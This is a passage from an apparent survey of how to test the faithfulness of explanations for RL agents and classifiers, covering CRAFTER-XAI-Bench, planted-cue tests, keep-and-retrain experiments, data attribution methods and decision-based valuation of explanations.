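Explanations can be tested without a planted cue by running the agent on edited states, as Atrey and colleagues did with Atari games. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which uses this method to score explanations written in ordinary language. The benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three policies trained with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Each of its 41 scenarios consists of a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent made a pickaxe rather than a sword.

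The score, called simulation accuracy, is the fraction of predictions that match the policy's actions. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each consisting of a claim, an edit to the state and the action that should follow. For example, if the explanation says the agent makes a pickaxe because it has stone, the model might propose removing the stone and predict that the agent will go mining. The benchmark then makes each edit, runs the policy and checks whether it takes the predicted action. If four of the five predictions match, the explanation scores 0.8.

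Kim and colleagues gave their explanation systems four tools. They treat State Editing and MACE as faithful by construction because both tools produce their output by running the policy itself. State Editing returns the policy's action in an altered state, and MACE searches for changes that alter the action. Kim and colleagues treat SHAP, which scores features, and HIGHLIGHTS as useful but unreliable. Even the first two tools guarantee only results about particular edited states. If removing the iron from one state leaves the action unchanged, a language model can still draw the wrong general conclusion from that result.

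The paper's own system, FAX, drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones with the two faithful tools before writing the final version.

| Source of the explanation | Simulation accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX without verification | 0.17 | 0.90 |
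| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |

A language model rated the system's unverified explanations as informative as its verified ones, but fewer than one in five predictions drawn from the unverified explanations came true. The improvement came from testing the claims, since reflecting on the draft and rewriting it did not help. When Kim and colleagues scored both versions on identical drafts, testing raised accuracy by 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28).

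The size of FAX's lead is less certain. FAX checks its claims by editing states, and the benchmark scores them the same way, so FAX has the kind of advantage that StateMask had on its fidelity test. Kim and colleagues did not compare FAX with a system that makes as many extra queries without aiming them at specific claims. Each explanation also gets its own tests, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of states for testing every explanation.

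Another risk is that the language model predicts the action from general knowledge of the game rather than from the explanation. Kim and colleagues found signs of this on three tabular datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model with no access to the classifier wrote explanations that scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and beat every system that did have access. They then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers to make general knowledge less useful. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their results table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX's rose from 0.70 to 0.71.

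General knowledge seems to help much less in Crafter, where the model without tools scored only 0.14. Swapping the explanations would check this directly, for instance by using one written for the diamond seeker to predict the pacifist's actions. If accuracy hardly changed, the predictions would not depend on anything specific to the policy.

### From constructed cases to ordinary agents

A method that finds a planted cue may still miss a dependence that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attribution could detect a classifier's reliance on a visible cue, such as a tag or a pattern of stripes, when the tester knew what to look for, but was less effective for a blurred background. When the tester had only images without the cue, none of the methods could reliably distinguish classifiers that relied on it from normal ones. This is partly unavoidable, since an attribution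 map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the cue for classifiers that did not use it.

A study with 200 people gave similar results. No explanation method helped participants who had not heard about possible cues. Among those who had, the only method that helped was one that tests for a concept the user names, and it helped only with visible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues. Both studies concern classifiers, but the elapsed-time shortcut would have been just as hard to notice in ordinary episodes, where the clock and the true count usually agree.

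Planted cues are also easier to find than most cues that agents rely on in practice, because they tend to be conspicuous, confined to one place and almost perfectly correlated with the action. A tester can vary the difficulty by training separate robots with the trolley in 60%, 80% and 100% of the right-turn demonstrations, then measuring how much each robot relies on it. Plotting the method's score against that reliance shows the weakest reliance the method can detect. A method that succeeds only when reliance is above 0.9 is unlikely to be much use on an agent that combines many weak cues.

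In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test ordinary robot policies by measuring the share of importance that falls on parts of the image irrelevant to the task. They report that this share predicts how well a policy generalises, which is evidence that the scores are informative outside constructed cases. But someone has to decide which parts are irrelevant, and a correlation across policies does not show that any particular importance map is right.

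Explanations can also be tested by whether they help someone repair an agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, not yet run, in which a language model has to fix a deliberately broken agent with the help of one explanation method. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The score is the repaired agent's performance, compared with that of agents repaired without any explanation method and agents repaired by a model that has been told the fault. The comparison without a method is important because, as Rachum and colleagues point out, tools for auditing language models often do well when tested alone but then fail to help an investigator.

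## What passing or failing shows about faithfulness

Suppose agents retrained on the data that an explanation ranks highest do better than agents retrained on random data under the same budget. It is tempting to conclude that the importance scores are faithful, but that conclusion needs four assumptions:

1. The choice of data caused the difference, rather than chance or an unequal budget.
2. Data that produces better new agents is data that the original agent's behaviour depended on.
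3. The selection was good because the scores contain information about that agent.
4. If the selected items are good as a group, their individual scores are right.

Matched baselines and enough training runs can rule out chance and unequal budgets, but the other three assumptions can fail even in a perfectly run experiment.

### Useful data and data the agent used

Suppose the delivery robot's training stopped before it reached the last 20 of 100 demonstrations. Those 20 are the cleanest, and a quality score ranks them first. New robots trained on them may well outperform robots trained on a random 20, but the original robot's behaviour cannot depend on demonstrations it was never trained on.

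The same distinction arises with input features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. They explained the model with two versions of the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among contributors. The interventional version, which changes each feature independently of the others, gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version, which follows correlations in the data, gave it some credit because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

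Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores were better for showing loan applicants how to lower a model's estimate of their risk. Observational scores were better for finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response, because that task is about the biology rather than a particular model. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) proves that no scoring rule with the standard Shapley properties can always give the same scores to the data and to a perfectly accurate model, except in the trivial case where no feature has any value.

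*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes functional from risk-based importance. A feature has no functional importance if changing it never changes the model's output. It has no risk-based importance if the best model without it makes no more errors than the best model with it. A retraining test is closer to the risk-based definition, since new agents can learn to make the best use of whatever data they get. A pass is therefore direct evidence that the material is useful. It is evidence that the original agent used the material only if that agent learned to use what was useful, and *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that trained models can ignore relevant features.

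### The retrained agent is a different agent

*EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that retraining changes a model's parameters, so the test no longer evaluates the explanation on the model that the explanation describes. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, object similarly to data scores computed by retraining, because these scores are the same for every model an algorithm produces from the same data. Cowling's four policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations would all get the same explanation, although one always started moving and another usually didn't.

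The best defense of testing claims about training data by retraining is that the claims are themselves about retraining. "The robot turns right because of these demonstrations" means that a robot trained without them would not turn right, and the most direct check is to train one. The tester should then state the claim as one about what training usually produces.

This reply doesn't work for features, since Gross and colleagues found different feature rankings in policies that behaved identically. A tester can stay closer to the original agent by keeping the top-ranked inputs and fine-tuning only the agent's last layer. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* argues that the frozen layers should still work at least partly if the inputs they rely on remain, and that they cannot change to use features the original model ignored.

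Another option is to attribute credit within the original training run. The simplest version of Wang and colleagues' method credits training example z with

C(z) ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, v) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

The sum covers the updates that used z, ηₜ and wₜ are the learning rate and weights at update t, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. C(z) estimates how much training on z lowered the loss on a validation example v. If the gradients are (2, 1) for v and (1, −1) for z, one update at a learning rate of 0.1 gives C(z) = 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. On the language model GPT-2, the estimate was generally within 10% of the true effect of a single update.

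But the method takes the rest of the run as given, so it does not show what the model would have become without z. To check the scores, Wang and colleagues removed the negatively scored data and trained a new model, which learned faster. This is good evidence that the method helps clean data, but the check again used a different model from the one the scores described.

### Matching the test to the claim

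Two data scores can disagree even when both are right. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an influence claim by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the training that follows the change. They varied these one at a time for a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could calculate influence accurately. The ranking of examples changed when they measured the effect on the logit instead of the loss, and when they increased an example's weight instead of removing it. A tester should therefore check that the test and the score use the same three choices before counting a disagreement as an error.

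*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) considers agents that collect their own data. It compares two ways to measure the effect of cancelling what an agent learned from one experience, either by replaying the original log afterwards or by letting the agent collect new data. In one example, the two effects have opposite signs.

Suppose a learning robot happens upon a slow route to the dock. Learning from that trip makes it favour the slow route, but also brings it near the dock often enough to discover a fast route. If the tester deletes the trip and retrains the robot on the later log, the log still contains the fast route and the robot may improve, but if the robot has to explore again without that trip, it may never find the dock.

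### Scores built from returns and checked with returns

R2RISE computes its scores from returns, and Zheng and colleagues also used returns to test them. The test would be circular if it reused the training runs that produced the scores, but they avoided this kind of circularity by training new agents. To see the problem with reusing runs, suppose 20 trajectories are equally valuable, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top ten would beat the bottom ten by about 15 points on the original runs, while the average difference on new runs would be zero.

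However, they used the same demonstrations, games and measure of success for scoring and testing. A tester can reduce this overlap in several ways:

- **New seeds and evaluation episodes** show whether the scores reflect more than lucky runs.
- **New starting positions or tasks** show whether the selection helps only in the situations used for scoring.
- **New demonstrations** show whether the finding generalises. If the top frames mostly show grasping, grasping frames from fresh recordings should help too.
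- **A new outcome**, such as agreement with the original agent's actions, shows whether the scores reflect anything besides return.

The first three are enough if the claim is only that certain data raises the return, but a claim about how the agent behaves also requires the new outcome.

### Good groups, good rankings and rules that ignore the agent

A test of the top ten demonstrations as a group gives the same result regardless of how an explanation orders them within the group. To check the order, a tester can compare the top five with the next five, or predict the results of training on many different subsets.

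A group chosen by individual scores can also be poor even when each score is correct. Suppose demonstrations A and B each teach a robot the left turn, C and D each teach it the right turn, and each turn contributes half of its success rate. Data Shapley, which averages what an item adds to every possible subset of the others, gives all four a score of 0.25. But a robot trained on A and C succeeds every time, while one trained on A and B succeeds half the time.

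Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, identify this as a key reason why the top-scored data sometimes does no better than random data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows that without assumptions about how items combine, choosing the top-scored items can be no better than guessing. Tian and colleagues instead score each item separately for each validation example, then choose a group, giving an item less credit for helping an example that other chosen items already help.

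A selection rule can also pass without using any information about the agent. On the Square task, keeping the shortest recordings did about as well as CUPID, but that rule ranks the data identically for every agent. Its scores could still be faithful, because faithfulness depends on whether scores are accurate, not on where they came from. Short recordings may have shaped the agent most, but the selection test cannot show whether they did.

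A stronger test would use two agents that learned different habits from the same recordings, such as one robot that turns at the sign and another that turns at the trolley. If each agent's own ranking reproduces its behaviour better than the other agent's ranking does, the scores contain information about the individual agent.

### When importance transfers to another learner

Accounts conflict on whether one algorithm's R2RISE map helps another, but even a clear success could have two explanations. The frames may be useful for training almost any learner, perhaps because they are clean recordings of a difficult moment. Or the two learners may depend on the same thing, for instance because both use the same type of network.

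If the advantage persists with a third learner that has little in common with the first two, it probably comes from the data. If it disappears, the first two may share something that the third lacks. A simple quality filter is also a useful comparison, because if it transfers equally well, there is no need to assume a shared dependence.

Neither explanation shows that the original agent depended on the frames. Comparing a learner's own map with one from another algorithm gives more specific evidence. Suppose GAIL agents score 40 on random frames, 50 on behaviour cloning's top frames and 56 on GAIL's own top frames. Then 10 of the 16 points gained over random frames carry over between algorithms, and 6 are specific to GAIL. Both maps need the same number of training runs, because a less noisy map could lead to higher scores for that reason alone. A failure to transfer isn't evidence against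 an explanation, since different learners may depend on different data.

### Reading a failed test

Redundancy can sink a correct explanation in a removal test, as *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) also points out.

Small experiments also miss real effects. With agents as variable as those in the block-pushing task, a comparison of five per group would miss a true gain of 5 points about three times in four. Vary and colleagues add that attribution scores are noisy, partly because they depend on the randomness of the trained model used to compute them. A single ranking may therefore fail even though an average of several would pass. That failure is evidence against the ranking, but not necessarily against the method.

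A confidence interval helps show whether a failure is informative. If the interval for the gain runs from −1 to 1 point, a large benefit at that budget is unlikely. If it runs from −4 to 9, a large benefit is still plausible, so the failure shows very little.

A positive control is also worth the extra training runs. The tester adds faulty recordings to the data, then trains agents on a selection that leaves them out. If even this selection does not beat random selection, the test is too weak or the budget is wrong, and the explanation's failure is weak evidence that it is unfaithful.

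### What each pattern of results supports

The table covers tests that keep the top-ranked material and retrain. "Beats random" means a higher return than the matched random baseline, and "transfers" means the selection also beats random with a different learning algorithm. "Reproduces behaviour" means the new agents match the original's actions better than the random baseline, and about as well as replicas trained on all the data. Each entry gives the strongest conclusion that pattern of results supports.

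| Beats random | Transfers | Reproduces behaviour | Training data | Moments | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Enough to teach this behaviour, and useful to other learners | Examples of these moments teach this behaviour and help other learners | Enough information for this behaviour, and useful to other learners |
| Yes | No | Yes | Enough to teach this behaviour with this algorithm | Examples of these moments teach it with this algorithm | Enough information for it with this algorithm |
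| Yes | Yes | No | Good training data for several learners | Good moments for several learners to practise | Useful inputs for several learners |
| Yes | No | No | Good training data for this algorithm | Good moments for this algorithm to practise | Useful inputs for this algorithm |
| No | Either | Yes | Enough to teach this behaviour, good or bad | Examples of these moments teach it, good or bad | Enough information for it, good or bad |
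| No | Yes | No | Useful only to the other algorithm | Useful practice only for the other algorithm | Useful inputs only for the other algorithm |
| No | No | No | No support at this budget | No support at this budget | No support at this budget |

Training on the demonstrations that taught the original robot to turn at the trolley can reproduce its behaviour and still lower the return. A test that measures only return would therefore wrongly reject an explanation that credits those demonstrations for the turn.

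No row in the table shows that the original agent needed the top-ranked material. For training data, showing this requires a test in which removing the top-ranked data makes the behaviour disappear more often than removing random data does. For moments and features, it requires an intervention on the original agent, such as overriding its action or editing the object in the simulator.

### Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

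Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a different standard. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task, which requires an unknown fact, a set of possible actions and a payoff for each combination. They then define three quantities:

- **Theoretic value** is the best possible expected payoff with all the available information, minus the best possible payoff without any information about the case.
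- **Human-complementary value** is the part of the best possible payoff that people's unaided decisions do not already capture.
- **Behavioural value** is the change in people's average payoff when they get the explanation, measured in a randomised experiment.

Suppose half of all delivery robots rely on a trolley. Deploying one of these robots loses 30, deploying any other robot earns 10, and holding a robot back earns 0. Without information about the robot, the best choice is to hold it back. An operator who could always tell the two kinds apart would earn 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so the theoretic value is 5. If explanations raise operators' average payoff from 0.5 to 2, their behavioural value is 1.5.

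An ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation, because in this framework the explanation is computed from them. An explanation can help people only by getting them to use information they would otherwise miss.

A meaningless explanation can help people make better judgments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (interval 7 to 13), and heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (interval 3 to 10), so most of the benefit did not require the highlights to be right. In two other tasks, where people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

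A faithful explanation can likewise be useless if it tells people what they already know or if no available decision depends on it. Usefulness and faithfulness are more closely linked when the outcome of a decision depends on how the agent works. For example, an operator may be deciding whether to deploy a robot where there are no trolleys. An explanation that wrongly attributes the robot's behavior to the sign would lead the operator to deploy a robot that fails.

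By this standard, a keep-and-retrain test already measures how useful an explanation is for choosing which data to train on next. Someone who wants to know whether deleting certain recordings would remove an agent's dangerous habit needs a prediction test instead.
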